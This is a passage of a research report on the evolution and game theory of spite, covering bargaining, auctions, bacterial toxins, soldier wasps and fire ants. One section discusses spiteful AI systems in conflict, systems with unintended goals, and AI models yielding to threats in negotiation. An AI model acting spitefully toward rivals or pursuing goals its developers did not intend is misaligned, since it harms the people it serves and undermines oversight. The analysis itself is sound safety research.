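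Spite narrows the bargaining range in two ways. A fight hurts each side less because the other side's loss partly makes up for its own, which multiplies the width of the range by 1 − a. The division of the pie also matters more because each side values keeping a share from the other, which divides the width by 1 + a. If fighting costs each side 0.1, the range is 0.2 wide for selfish parties and about 0.067 wide when a is 0.5.

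When a is 1, the range vanishes. Each side then cares only about the difference between them, and a fight that costs both the same leaves the expected difference where it was. Above 1, no split can satisfy both. Fearon's argument makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, and parties this spiteful come close to that. (The exact cutoff assumes that they don't mind risk. Parties that dislike gambling would still have some deals they preferred to a fight.)

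Selection on relative payoff implies a particular value of a. Under Schaffer's condition, an individual in a population of N behaves as if it put a weight of 1/(N − 1) on each competitor's payoff. With this value of a, the width of the range becomes

2c(N − 2)/N.

| Competitors | Spite weight (a) | Width of range if c = 0.1 | Share of the selfish range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.067 | 33% |
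| 5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.196 | 98% |

This conclusion comes from a calculation made for this report, which puts the weight from Schaffer's model into Fearon's. Neither Schaffer nor Fearon drew it. The calculation assumes that parties shaped by such selection also bargain as if relative payoff were their goal.

The third competitor makes so much difference because it gains on both of the others when they fight. With only two competitors, no one else benefits from their losses.

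### When a narrow range leads to fights

A narrow range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting doesn't cause fights by itself. Suppose A can make one demand, which B must either accept or fight over. If A knows the most B will concede rather than fight, A demands that much and B accepts, however narrow the range. Fearon concludes that rational parties who can divide what they are contesting fight only if they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or if they can't commit to keeping a deal.

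With private information, a larger demand brings A more if B accepts but also makes B more likely to fight. The table applies Fearon's model to a case where each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by an amount between 0 and 0.2. Every amount in that range is equally likely, and only B knows the actual one. A spiteful side has a weight of 0.5, which the other side knows.

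| Who is spiteful | Share A demands | Chance of a fight | Average combined cost of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.55 | 25% | 0.031 |
| A only | 0.58 | 40% | 0.056 |
| B only | 0.50 | 25% | 0.031 |
| Both | 0.53 | 50% | 0.075 |

When both parties are spiteful, A demands slightly less than a selfish A would demand of a selfish B, but they fight twice as often. B refuses demands that a selfish party would have accepted, and A is less worried about a refusal because a fight would hurt B too.

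A can't solve the problem by asking B how much it would lose in a fight. B would give whatever answer led to the smallest demand, true or not, so A has no reason to believe it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected some bluster from Russia, and the warning had little effect on them. A state can make a threat more believable by mobilizing troops, but that creates a real risk of war.

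Commitment problems can cause a fight even when both sides know everything. Suppose A's chance of winning is 55 percent if it strikes first and 45 percent if B does. To prevent an attack, a deal must give each side enough to forgo striking first. If fighting costs each side 0.1, selfish parties can keep the peace when A gets between 0.45 and 0.55 of the prize. If both have a spite weight of 0.5, A needs at least 0.517, but B will accept a deal only if A gets at most 0.483. No deal can then keep both from attacking, although both would prefer an even split to a fight if someone could enforce it.

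Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out every deal among ordinary states. He thinks it more often makes other problems worse by leaving fewer deals to find. Spite also leaves fewer deals, so a smaller first-strike advantage is enough to rule them all out. Spite similarly lowers the threshold for attacking when one side is growing stronger and can't promise not to use its strength later. The declining side attacks if it expects to lose enough bargaining power relative to the cost of war, and a spiteful party counts that cost as smaller.

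### When spite wins better terms

In the table above, B benefits from being the only spiteful side. A knows that B is harder to satisfy, so it lowers its demand from 0.55 to 0.50, and they fight no more often than before.

The ultimatum game, where refusal leaves both players with nothing, is a simpler case. A responder with spite weight a refuses any share below a/(1 + a), which is a third of the sum when a is 0.5. A selfish proposer who knows this will offer a third instead of almost nothing. The responder gets this larger offer even with no interest in fairness, like the spiteful responders that Brañas-Garza and colleagues identified.

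Spite can also pay where nobody makes an offer. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, studied pairs of players who know each other's preferences and respond rationally to them. Selection then acts on the preferences according to the absolute payoffs they bring, so getting ahead of the other player has no value in itself. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, set out the model with the payoff

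own action × (κ × other's action + m − own action),

where m is a positive constant and κ is negative if each player's action hurts the other. The stable weight on the other player's payoff is κ/(2 − κ). It is positive, meaning altruistic, when the players' actions help each other, and negative when they do harm.

The two firms from the section on small populations fit this formula with κ = −1. The stable weight is −1/3, so the stable spite weight, a, is one third.

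| Firm A | Firm B | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Spiteful | Selfish | 36 | 27 | 972 | 729 |
| Spiteful | Spiteful | 33.75 | 33.75 | 759 | 759 |

A spiteful firm is willing to flood the market, so its selfish rival cuts back to protect the price. The spiteful firm therefore earns more than it would have if it were selfish. But the rival can then raise its own profit from 729 to 759 by becoming spiteful too, which leaves both worse off than two selfish firms.

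The advantage of spite depends on the other side backing down. In the Tullock contest with one spiteful contestant, the selfish rival barely cut its spending, so spite brought no advantage.

The benefit of spite also depends on the other side knowing about the preference. In an earlier working paper, *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov found that only selfish preferences are stable when players can't observe each other's preferences. This is a serious limitation, because anyone can claim to be spiteful. But a party that others wrongly believe to be spiteful gets the same concessions as one that really is. Fearon makes a related point about states that fight losing wars, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to show that they are hard to subjugate.

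DiGiovanni and colleagues also object that the model assumes players always respond rationally to each other's preferences, when a player could instead commit to an action. If firm B makes 30 units whatever A does, a spiteful A makes 35 and earns 875, less than the 900 it would earn by being selfish. If players can commit this way, spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If thinking also reduces a player's payoff, the stable strategy in a single game is to take the ordinary Nash equilibrium action every time.

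Some researchers argue that spite can still evolve among players who face many different games, because learning a separate action for each game is demanding, while a single preference can guide behavior in all of them. In their simulations, altruistic and spiteful preferences returned when the penalty on game-specific rules was large enough.

### Bidding to raise a rival's price

An auction gives spiteful parties another way to hurt each other. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder should bid exactly what the item is worth to it. A spiteful bidder who expects to lose can bid more than that to raise the winner's price, but it risks winning by accident and paying more than the item is worth to it.

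In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham derived how spiteful bidders behave when they don't know each other's valuations. Suppose two bidders each have a spite weight of 0.5 and value the item at anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other's bid, a bidder who values the item at 60 would bid 70. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, the same bidder would bid 36 instead of the 30 a selfish bidder would offer, because a spiteful bidder who loses is also hurt by the other's profit.

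The seller earns more from these bidders, who pay an average of 40 in the first-price auction and 50 in the second-price one, than from selfish bidders, who would pay 33 in either. Brandt and colleagues show that second-price auctions bring in more than first-price ones whenever bidders are at all spiteful but still care about their own profit. If bidders are spiteful to different degrees, the case *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* examines, the item may go to someone who values it less.

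Bidders in some radio spectrum auctions appear to have acted out of spite. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, in which the Cellcom group paid 30 percent more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive said its rivals had chosen to hurt it, and the company challenged the auction in court but lost. In Switzerland in 2012, Sunrise paid 34 percent more than Swisscom for an inferior bundle.

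These prices don't prove malice, because the bidders also compete for telephone customers and a company may profit later from having used up a rival's budget. Harming a rival can also cost a bidder almost nothing in a combinatorial clock auction. Once the first stage has allocated everything, a bidder sure of its own bundle can place extra bids that only raise what others pay.

Aradhye and colleagues asked which single-item auctions leave no opportunity for spite, even for mildly spiteful bidders, who harm others only when it costs them nothing. If bidders must also have no reason to lie about their valuations or regret taking part, the seller has to approach them one at a time, in a fixed order and at prices set in advance. No bidder can then influence what others pay. But an early buyer may get an item that someone later in the order wanted more, and this method can't treat all bidders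 alike.

### Conflict between AI systems

Macé and colleagues apply the bargaining argument to advanced AI systems that might come into conflict over resources. A spiteful system would find a destructive conflict less bad and winning it more rewarding, and both effects narrow the bargaining range. They add that spite could stop systems that do what humans want from forming alliances to deter systems that don't.

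They also caution that spite need not raise the expected cost of conflict, and it doesn't in the example where only B is spiteful.

The same case shows a risk in making AI systems less spiteful, since other systems that know about the change may demand more. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know what determines a system's preferences or may already have committed to a course of action. They also think reducing spite matters most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended, and worse deals for such a system are less of a concern. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than harm.

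Their first reason also matters for how likely spite is to arise. If rivals can't tell how spiteful a system is, being spiteful can't win it concessions, which removes one way selection could favor spite. Selection on relative performance could still favor it, since that doesn't require anyone to know the system's preferences.

Current AI models give way to tough bargainers. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), models divided resources with a teammate and tried to find the split with the highest combined value. Frontier models found it in 84 percent of runs with an ordinary teammate, but in only 14 percent when the teammate pushed, used guilt and threatened to walk away. In a task about camping supplies, Claude Opus 5.5 first proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 after the teammate threatened to walk away. This suggests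 that a system with a reputation for walking away could extract concessions from AI models. It isn't evidence that the models are spiteful, because the teammate's toughness was part of the test.

Future AI systems may be better than states at avoiding fights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that they could use new kinds of credible commitment and mutual transparency, which would address both problems Fearon identified. As long as the spite weight is below 1, some deal is better for both sides than fighting, and systems that could verify each other's costs and promises should be able to reach it. But transparency would also let a spiteful system prove that it is spiteful, and in Possajennikov's model, spite can spread under that condition.

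## Experiments with bacteria that poison their competitors

Bacteria are convenient for testing these models because researchers can control which strains meet, in what proportions, and how widely they compete afterwards. Nearly all bacteria make bacteriocins, protein toxins that kill closely related strains, often of the same species. The toxin gene sits next to a gene for an immunity protein, which protects any cell that has it, including the producer's clones. A strain without the immunity gene is vulnerable unless it lacks the receptor through which the toxin enters.

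Most of the experiments used *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. Biologists call its bacteriocins pyocins. One of them, pyocin S2, enters a cell through a receptor used to take up iron, then destroys the cell's DNA. Only a few cells release pyocins at any one time, and they do so by bursting. In 2011, Inglis and colleagues thought it was unclear whether cells had to burst to release small, soluble pyocins such as S2. *Similar weapons play different roles in bacterial competition* (Booth, Sharp and Foster, 2026) describes bursting as the normal way cells release these too.

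A cell that bursts to release toxin has no more offspring, and its victims die as well, so the act looks like spite. Its clone-mates gain because they get the food that the victims would have eaten, but only if they are close enough to reach it. In shaken liquid, toxin-producing *E. coli* have an advantage only when they make up more than about 2 percent of the population, but in soft agar, where cells stay put, they have an advantage even at one in a million. Brown, West and colleagues (2009), in *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention*, add that a fixed structure lets the toxin from rare killers build up to an effective dose.

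### What the theory predicts for the host

Many of these bacteria are parasites, so their conflicts affect how much they harm their host, which biologists call virulence. Earlier theories had linked virulence to kinship in two opposite ways. Closely related parasites might use up their host more slowly and so be less harmful, or they might cooperate better in overcoming it and so be more harmful.

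Gardner, West and Buckling (2004), in *Bacteriocins, spite and virulence*, predicted a U-shaped relationship between kinship and harm to the host for parasites that poison each other. As in the model of Gardner and West, toxin production is most advantageous at intermediate kinship. The bacteria do each other the most damage there, so the host should suffer least.

### Varying the share of producers

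Inglis, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested both parts of the prediction by mixing a producer with a sensitive strain in different proportions. The producer's advantage was greatest when the two started in equal numbers, according to Bhattacharya (2018). In caterpillars, virulence was lowest and the bacteria grew more slowly at intermediate proportions. The slower growth supports the proposed mechanism as well as the outcome.

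Two years later, Inglis and colleagues measured how much making the toxin slowed growth by comparing the producer with a mutant that was genetically the same except that it could not make pyocin S2. Grown separately, the producer multiplied more slowly than the sensitive strain, while the mutant grew as fast as the sensitive strain. When the researchers put producer and sensitive cells in the same tube for 96 hours, the producer increased its share of the population if it started at 1 percent or more. At 0.1 percent, it killed too few competitors to make up for its slower growth. The mutant had no such advantage when mixed with the sensitive strain, which is good evidence that the toxin was responsible.

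Their main experiment varied relatedness and the scale of competition separately. Each population consisted of six tubes, with producers and sensitive cells equally common overall. In some populations every tube started with both strains, and in others each tube had only one. After ten hours of growth, the researchers chose the founders of the next set of tubes. To make competition local, they took equal numbers of cells from each tube, so a tube that had grown well had no advantage. To make it global, they pooled the tubes first, so the most productive ones contributed more. They repeated this for five transfers and ran the experiment six times.

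| | Local competition | Global competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Both strains in each tube** | Producers increased | Producers increased |
| **One strain in each tube** | No significant change | Producers died out |

As predicted, producers did better in mixed tubes and under local competition, though mixing had a much stronger effect. The evidence on local competition is also less direct than it looks, because much of the contrast comes from the single-strain tubes in the bottom row, where producers never met a victim. There, local competition only protected the producers from the consequences of their slow growth. The effect tended to be larger in these tubes, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also started with producers at 50 percent, where their model predicts that the scale of competition matters least, so a repeat in which producers were rare would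 be a better test.

Mixing also helps explain the result of an experiment by Vigneux and colleagues, which Inglis and colleagues discuss. *Xenorhabdus*, bacteria that live in worms and kill insects, produced more toxin when they dispersed widely. Dispersal makes competition less local, which should discourage spite, but it also brings toxin producers into contact with strains they can kill.

### Poisoning cheats

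Besides poisoning each other, *P. aeruginosa* cells release a molecule called pyoverdine when iron is scarce. Pyoverdine binds iron so that cells can absorb it. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can use the iron, including cheats that make little or no pyoverdine.

In *Spite versus Cheats*, Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012) tested how a toxin producer that also supplied pyoverdine, an iron-binding compound, would do against cheats. To obtain cheats, they grew the toxin-sensitive strain without enough iron for about 14 generations and picked colonies whose output of iron-binding compounds had dropped by more than 60 percent. They then grew the producer with either the original sensitive strain or the cheats, at seven starting proportions from 0.1 to 99.9 percent.

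The toxin was again most useful at intermediate shares against the original strain, but against cheats it was useful at high shares too. The researchers suggest two reasons. When most cells supply pyoverdine, the whole group grows quickly, so the fixed burden of the toxin matters less. Cheats also multiply by exploiting the producers, so a population that starts with few victims ends up with more.

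The team then injected caterpillars with 10,000 bacteria each, 20 caterpillars per treatment, and checked them every half hour. Toxin producers made up 1, 50 or 99 percent of the dose, and cheats made up the rest. The U-shape disappeared, and caterpillars survived longest when producers made up 1 or 50 percent. They died sooner at 99 percent, where there was plenty of pyoverdine and little killing between strains. The researchers' extended model had predicted this, but the result means that nobody could predict virulence from the toxin without knowing what else the strains were doing.

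Inglis and colleagues suggest that the toxin acts as punishment, since it harms strains that don't contribute. Pyocin S2 enters cells through the pyoverdine receptor, so a cell that evolves to exploit another strain's pyoverdine may expose itself to that strain's toxin. But a dead cheat cannot start cooperating, so this isn't punishment in the three-step sense that Raihani and Bshary quote. In the model by Inglis and colleagues, the toxin also couldn't spread among cooperators from very low numbers, which leaves open how it became common.

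### Mixed infections and natural strains

Massey, Buckling and ffrench-Constant (2004), in *Interference competition and parasite virulence*, infected caterpillars with pairs of bacterial strains. When only one strain could kill the other, it eliminated its competitor, and the caterpillars died at the same rate as those infected with the killer alone. When each strain could kill the other, both persisted and did less harm to the caterpillars than a single strain would have.

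Bacterial strains that poison each other may both survive if they grow in separate patches. In *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms*, Hashem and Van Impe (2022) simulated two strains, each sensitive to the other's toxin, growing on a surface from a thin mixed layer. Growth was slow at first while cells poisoned their neighbors. The survivors then formed separate patches, where most cells were surrounded by their own kind, and growth sped up. Mutual aggression therefore harmed the strains less than it did in a well-mixed liquid. The simulation included only two equally matched strains, so it doesn't show whether such patches would hold against a third.

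Laboratory strains may never have met in nature, so for *Spiteful interactions between sympatric natural isolates of Xenorhabdus bovienii benefit kin*, Bashey, Young and colleagues collected five strains of *Xenorhabdus* from the soil of a single hillside in Indiana. Two could inhibit a third, called the focal strain, and the other two could not. The researchers injected caterpillars with either one strain or equal numbers of the focal strain and one other, keeping the total dose the same. They ran the experiment twice, with 20 caterpillars per treatment.

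The inhibiting strains' growth advantage over the focal strain was more than twice that of the other two strains. This advantage disappeared when each strain grew alone in a caterpillar or shared one with a resistant species of *Xenorhabdus*, as expected if it came from poisoning a susceptible competitor. The team did not delete the toxin genes, so the evidence that the toxin was the cause is weaker than in *P. aeruginosa*, but these strains are much more likely to encounter each other outside the laboratory.

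Insects given a mixture of the focal strain and an inhibiting strain died at between 34 and 53 percent of the rate of insects given the inhibiting strain alone. When the partner strain was non-inhibiting, the death rate did not differ significantly from that in single infections. This doesn't quite fit Massey and colleagues' finding that one-way killing made no difference to the host. The slower deaths may be partly because a mixed dose contained only half as many inhibiting bacteria as a pure one, and most of the other half soon died.

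Relative death rates are a good measure for this purpose. In *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (2015), Cressler, McLeod and colleagues point out that models usually define virulence as the rate at which infection kills hosts, whereas experimenters often measure something else, such as the share of cases that die. They note that the two can even change in opposite directions.

The delay may also harm the winners. *Xenorhabdus* travels from one insect to the next inside its worms, and Bashey and colleagues report that in a closely related species, slower insect deaths made the parasites less likely to emerge successfully. A strain that outcompetes others inside its host can therefore still be outcompeted by strains from other hosts.

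### Genetic distance and shared food

Schoustra, Dench and colleagues (2012), in *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains*, found what looks like the same pattern in a different kind of data. They put drops of cell-free liquid from cultures of two laboratory strains of *P. aeruginosa* on 55 strains from cystic fibrosis patients, diluting the liquid until it no longer stopped growth. Both liquids were most effective against strains at an intermediate genetic distance from the strain that produced them. Heating the liquid removed the effect, which suggests the toxins were proteins, although the researchers didn't confirm that they were pyocins.

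Schoustra and colleagues argue against counting this as support for the prediction of Gardner and colleagues. In the theory, relatedness depends on what share of a producer's neighbors are its kin. Schoustra and colleagues measured how different each victim was from the producer, but they did not vary that share.

Their own explanation is that distant strains eat different things. Close relatives are immune, so poisoning them achieves nothing. Killing a very different strain also achieves little, because the producer's clone-mates can't use much of the food it leaves. To check this, the researchers tested which of 95 carbon compounds each strain could use. Overlap with the producers in the compounds used declined with genetic distance, but distance accounted for only 10 to 16 percent of the variation. Inhibition also peaked at intermediate overlap, though the pattern was statistically significant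 for only one of the two producers.

Ecological overlap is a plausible explanation that still needs a direct test. It is partly compatible with kin selection, because spite can spread only if the actor's kin can use what the victim loses. But because overlap could also produce the hump in genetic distance, we can't infer from the hump whether kinship shaped the toxins. The hump may not be general, either. According to *Spatial structure maintains diversity of pyocin inhibition in household Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, studies of other environmental microbes have produced conflicting results.

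### Resistance and the choice of weapon

A cell that is immune to a toxin but doesn't make it is a real example of the falsebeards that threaten greenbeard genes. In *A competitive trade-off limits the selective advantage of increased antibiotic production*, Gerardin, Springer and Kishony (2016) grew toxin-producing, sensitive and resistant *E. coli* together on a solid surface. When sensitive colonies died, nearby producer colonies gained a lot, but so did resistant ones. Making more toxin could therefore reduce the producers' advantage, which may be why many natural strains make so little.

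Resistance can also make a toxin useless. Gordon, Riley and Pinou (1998) noted that most strains of *E. coli* resist most of the species' own bacteriocins, which suggests that these toxins have little role in competition within the species. They cautioned that the evidence came from haphazard collections of strains that might never have lived together. Bashey and colleagues note that strains can replace each other in a cycle. Producers displace sensitive cells, resistant cells displace producers, and sensitive cells displace resistant ones because resistance itself lowers fitness. High resistance at one moment could therefore result from earlier poisoning.

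If resistance were the main obstacle, one would expect bacteria to carry several toxins so that at least one would work. Booth and colleagues examined 517 *P. aeruginosa* genomes and found that over 90 percent had at least one S pyocin, the group that includes S2, and 53 percent had more than one. They used the strains' immunity genes and receptors to predict which others each strain could kill. Strains with more pyocins could kill more competitors, but mainly because they were more likely to have a rare one. A single rare pyocin was usually enough to target most other strains, and a second added little.

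Researchers edited a laboratory strain to make versions that were sensitive to one, two or all three of its S pyocins, and grew each version alongside the original in colonies on agar. Combinations sometimes killed more effectively than single toxins. Pyocin S5 was much more effective than S2 when iron was scarce, but S2 was more effective when iron was available. The two toxins enter cells through different iron receptors. Most models of spite treat the damage to the victim as constant, but here it varied with the availability of iron, so the same toxin could be worth making in some environments and not in others.

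### Whether the cell or the clone is the actor

Suppose a tube has room for 2,000 bacteria and contains 1,000 toxin producers from one clone and 1,000 sensitive cells. Ten producers burst, releasing toxin that kills 200 sensitive cells. If the survivors multiply equally until the tube is full again, there will be about 1,106 producers and 894 sensitive cells. The ten that burst have lost all their future offspring, but their clone has gained about 106 members, so bursting is spiteful if we treat the cell as the actor and selfish if we treat the clone as the actor.

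The experiments can't show whether making the toxin reduces a cell's own reproduction, because the researchers counted colonies of each strain and not the descendants of individual cells. Colony counts are the right measure of whether a toxin gene spreads. The argument that the producing cell is worse off rests on how the toxin is released. Inglis, Hall and Buckling, in *The Role of ‘Soaking’ in Spiteful Toxin Production in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, consider it unlikely that a producing cell gains directly from its own toxin, and a cell that bursts to release the toxin clearly can't.

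How much a cell sacrifices by bursting is less certain. Booth and colleagues note that cells make S pyocins in response to DNA damage, and a badly damaged cell may have had few descendants to lose. Researchers could measure this loss by counting how many similarly damaged cells recover when they can't make the toxin.

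## Observations of harm among wasps and ants

It is hard to say how much a bacterium gives up by bursting, but the sacrifice is clearer in *Copidosoma floridanum*, one of the parasitic wasps with sterile soldier larvae. A female commonly lays one male and one female egg in a moth's egg, and each wasp egg divides into many genetically identical larvae as the caterpillar grows. The soldiers have large jaws and kill other larvae, including their own brothers. They never molt, and they die when their siblings consume the caterpillar.

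### Whether soldiers spare their kin

Relatives often live close together and compete for the same food, so the effects of kinship and competition are hard to separate. Giron, Dunn and colleagues (2004) separated them in this wasp in *Aggression by polyembryonic wasp soldiers correlates with kinship but not resource competition*. Soldiers were more aggressive towards competitors that were less closely related to them, and their aggression did not vary with the level of competition for resources. This doesn't contradict the models of local competition, which are about whether such soldiers evolve, not whether a soldier adjusts its aggression to conditions in a particular caterpillar.

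Soldiers seem to recognize kin by the membrane around each larva. *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps* (Gardner, Hardy and colleagues, 2007) reports that attacks depended on relatedness when experimenters left the membrane in place or transplanted it, but not when they removed it.

Dunn, Dunn and colleagues got the opposite result in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (2014). They mated wild-strain females with males of either their own strain or a laboratory strain, which varied how closely the daughters were related to male larvae from the same maternal family. In 244 trials, they put a soldier in a dish for an hour with tissue that would have grown into larvae of the opposite sex. Female soldiers attacked more often than males, as in earlier work, but both sexes attacked close relatives more than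 distant ones.

The choice of soldiers may explain this. Females first produce tiny, immobile soldiers that mainly attack their own species, and later produce larger, mobile ones that can attack other parasites. The experiment could use only the later soldiers. All the less related broods also had fathers from a strain that had spent over 20 years in the laboratory, so some other difference between the strains could be responsible. The membrane experiments are more convincing because they changed the cue itself, but the 2014 test would be worth repeating with early soldiers.

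### Conflict over the number of males

Soldiers might defend the whole brood against other parasites, or female soldiers might kill their brothers so that their sisters get more food. Gardner and colleagues modeled both possibilities.

In wasps, bees and ants, fertilized eggs develop into females and unfertilized eggs into males, which have only their mother's genes. A female *Copidosoma* larva is genetically identical to her clone sisters but less related to her brothers, so she benefits from a brood with fewer males, while her brothers benefit from one with more. The size of this conflict depends on where the males mate. If all mating happens within the brood, a few males can fertilize every female, and additional males are wasted. The table gives the best share of males for each family member, calculated from Gardner and colleagues' equations, assuming that females don't leave before mating.

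| Males that leave before mating | Best for sisters | Best for the mother | Best for brothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As few as possible | As few as possible | As few as possible |
| 10% | 6% male | 7% male | 7% male |
| 50% | 18% male | 29% male | 37% male |
| All | 20% male | 50% male | 67% male |

Suppose half of all wasps are male and every male mates away from home. A brother is then worth a quarter as much to a female larva as a clone sister, and the average member of the brood is worth 0.625. If she becomes a soldier and kills three brothers, the genetic loss is 3 × 0.25, plus 1 for her own future offspring, or 1.75. If the rest of the brood uses all the food this frees, four more larvae survive, worth 4 × 0.625, or 2.5. Selection therefore favors becoming a soldier. Selection stops favoring it if less than 70 percent of the food reaches the brood, or once males make up only a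 fifth of the population and each has enough mates to be worth as much as a sister.

The model predicts mostly male soldiers if their main function is defense and mostly female soldiers if it is conflict over the sex ratio. In *C. floridanum* and related species, soldiers are mostly or entirely female. They prefer to kill males, which appear to hide in the caterpillar's fat, and the surviving brood can be as little as 10 percent male. Gardner and colleagues conclude that this conflict is the soldiers' main function, although soldiers that develop later do more to fight other species.

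The predominance of females among soldiers is weaker evidence than the killing of males, because females might make better soldiers. *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp* suggests that soldiers of both sexes first evolved to fight other parasites, and that males in North America later lost this function. Soldiers may therefore not have evolved to kill their brothers, even if that is now their main function.

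*Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* argues that the killing benefits even the genes of its victims, because their surviving clone brothers reproduce more. In its model, both sexes do best if about 94 to 98 percent of the males in a mixed brood die, which fits field data well. The argument is plausible if nearly all mating happens at home, as in the upper rows of the table. If males often mate elsewhere, brothers lose much more from the killing than sisters do. Either way, the dead males leave no offspring, so the killing counts as harm in Hamilton's classification.

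### Fire ant workers that kill queens

Some colonies of the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, have one queen and others have several. Keller and Ross (1998), in *Selfish genes*, studied multi-queen colonies in Georgia, where every egg-laying queen had one copy of each of two versions, B and b, of a gene called *Gp-9*. Queens with two copies of b die young without being attacked, but it was unclear what happened to queens with two copies of B.

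Keller and Ross kept young queens away from other queens for three days, which starts their reproductive development. They then returned the queens to their home colonies and watched for five minutes, without knowing which version of the gene each queen had.

| Age of queens | Attacked, no copy of b | Attacked, one copy | Attacked, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 days | 61% of 90 | 0 of 275 | 0 of 5 |
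| 11–14 days | 91% of 11 | 0 of 327 | 0 of 11 |

In a separate test in which nobody interrupted the attacks, all 50 victims died within 15 minutes.

The attackers were mostly carriers of b. In one comparison, 82.5 percent of the workers around attacked queens had the b version, compared with 59.3 percent of workers in the population. The true difference may be larger, because workers clustered so tightly around the queens that the researchers couldn't collect the attackers alone. Carriers were no more likely than other workers to attack ants of another species, so they weren't more aggressive in general.

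Workers seem to identify the queens by smell. When the researchers rubbed ten workers against queens without b, other workers killed four of them. None of the ten workers rubbed against queens with b died.

The surviving queens gain from the killing because a colony's output depends mainly on its number of workers, so fewer queens can produce about as many young. The killers lose little because they are sterile. The killing is therefore strong evidence for a greenbeard that works by harming noncarriers, but not an example of costly sacrifice. Keller and Ross think the main reason the b allele hasn't taken over completely is that two copies are lethal.

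Later genetic work helps explain why impostors haven't undermined the system. In *A Y-like social chromosome causes alternative colony organization in fire ants*, Wang, Wurm and colleagues compared DNA from the sons of different queens. In queens with both versions of the chromosome, the two versions exchange no DNA across a stretch of about 13 million base pairs, which covers more than half the chromosome and contains at least 616 genes. At least one large inversion, a section that runs in the opposite direction, prevents the exchange. The odor and the killing can therefore depend on different genes and still pass to offspring together.

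Biologists call such a block a supergene. Because it is large and has many other effects, it is harder to tell how much the killing contributes to its spread. Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*, note that the supergene also makes female larvae more likely to become queens. They found it in 83 percent of fertile adult males from multi-queen colonies, where ordinary inheritance would give 50 percent.

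To test whether workers killed males without the supergene, researchers put males in tubes that only workers could enter and leave. Workers killed over half the fertile males but did not spare carriers significantly more often than noncarriers. With only 28 fertile males, the test could have missed a moderate preference. However, most of the imbalance between carriers and noncarriers was already present in pupae, so something earlier in development probably causes it.

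A different supergene in Alpine silver ants makes workers more tolerant. De Gasperin, Blacher and colleagues (2025), in *Supergene regulation of ant social organization*, connected 146 pairs of laboratory colonies, each with one queen. The death rate among queens was 57 percent when the other colony's workers lacked the supergene, compared with 32 percent when those workers had inherited it from their fathers. Colonies with these workers often merged even when neither queen carried the supergene, so unlike fire ants, the workers also tolerated non-carriers. This supergene spreads partly because, when a mother has one copy, her eggs without it fail to develop.

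According to *A novel supergene regulates alternative dispersal morphs without variation in social organization*, a 2026 study of another ant, supergenes linked to the number of queens have probably evolved at least eight times. Other species may therefore have a system like the fire ant's, but in the silver ants a supergene affects the number of queens without making workers kill noncarriers.

### Worker policing

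Honeybee workers can't normally mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males. Other workers eat many of these eggs. The worker that laid an egg loses a son, the egg eater loses a little time and energy, and the queen's sons gain because the colony has more resources to raise them.

Foster and colleagues calculate that a honeybee worker's relatedness to other workers' sons, her nephews, is 0.15 on average, while her relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, is 0.25. If one brother grows up for every nephew she destroys, she gains 0.10 per egg. Nephews are less closely related to her because the queen mates with many males, so most workers are half sisters. The 0.15 figure assumes ten mates. This reason for policing would disappear if the queen had two mates, since nephews and brothers would then be equally related to the worker, or one, since her relatedness to nephews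 would then be higher, at 0.375.

Foster and colleagues classify policing as Wilsonian spite because a third party benefits. Other biologists have called it indirect altruism for the same reason. Policing could also be selfish if a worker that eats eggs also lays her own, since she would be removing her offspring's competitors. Ruling this out requires knowing which workers police and whether they ever reproduce. The case for spite is therefore strongest where the policing workers are effectively sterile.

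In several ant species, workers kill their brothers so that the colony can raise more sisters. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to a brother and 0.75 to a full sister, so replacing a brother with a full sister brings a much larger benefit than each replacement in policing. Workers could get a similar result by feeding their sisters more, but the evidence suggests that they kill their brothers. Foster and colleagues consider this a reason to distinguish spite from altruism, even though both benefit relatives.

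### Fighting among fig wasps

Some male fig wasps fight to the death over the females in their fig, even though many of their rivals may be brothers. Stuart West and others compared fig wasp species in 2001 and found that fighting varied with the competition for mates, not with how closely related the males were. Local competition could explain why males do not fight less in species where they are more closely related. A male that spares his brother leaves a rival for himself and his other brothers, which cancels the benefit of sparing a relative.

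The winner also gets more mates, which supports the view of Patel and colleagues that the fighting is selfish.

### Why confirmed cases are few

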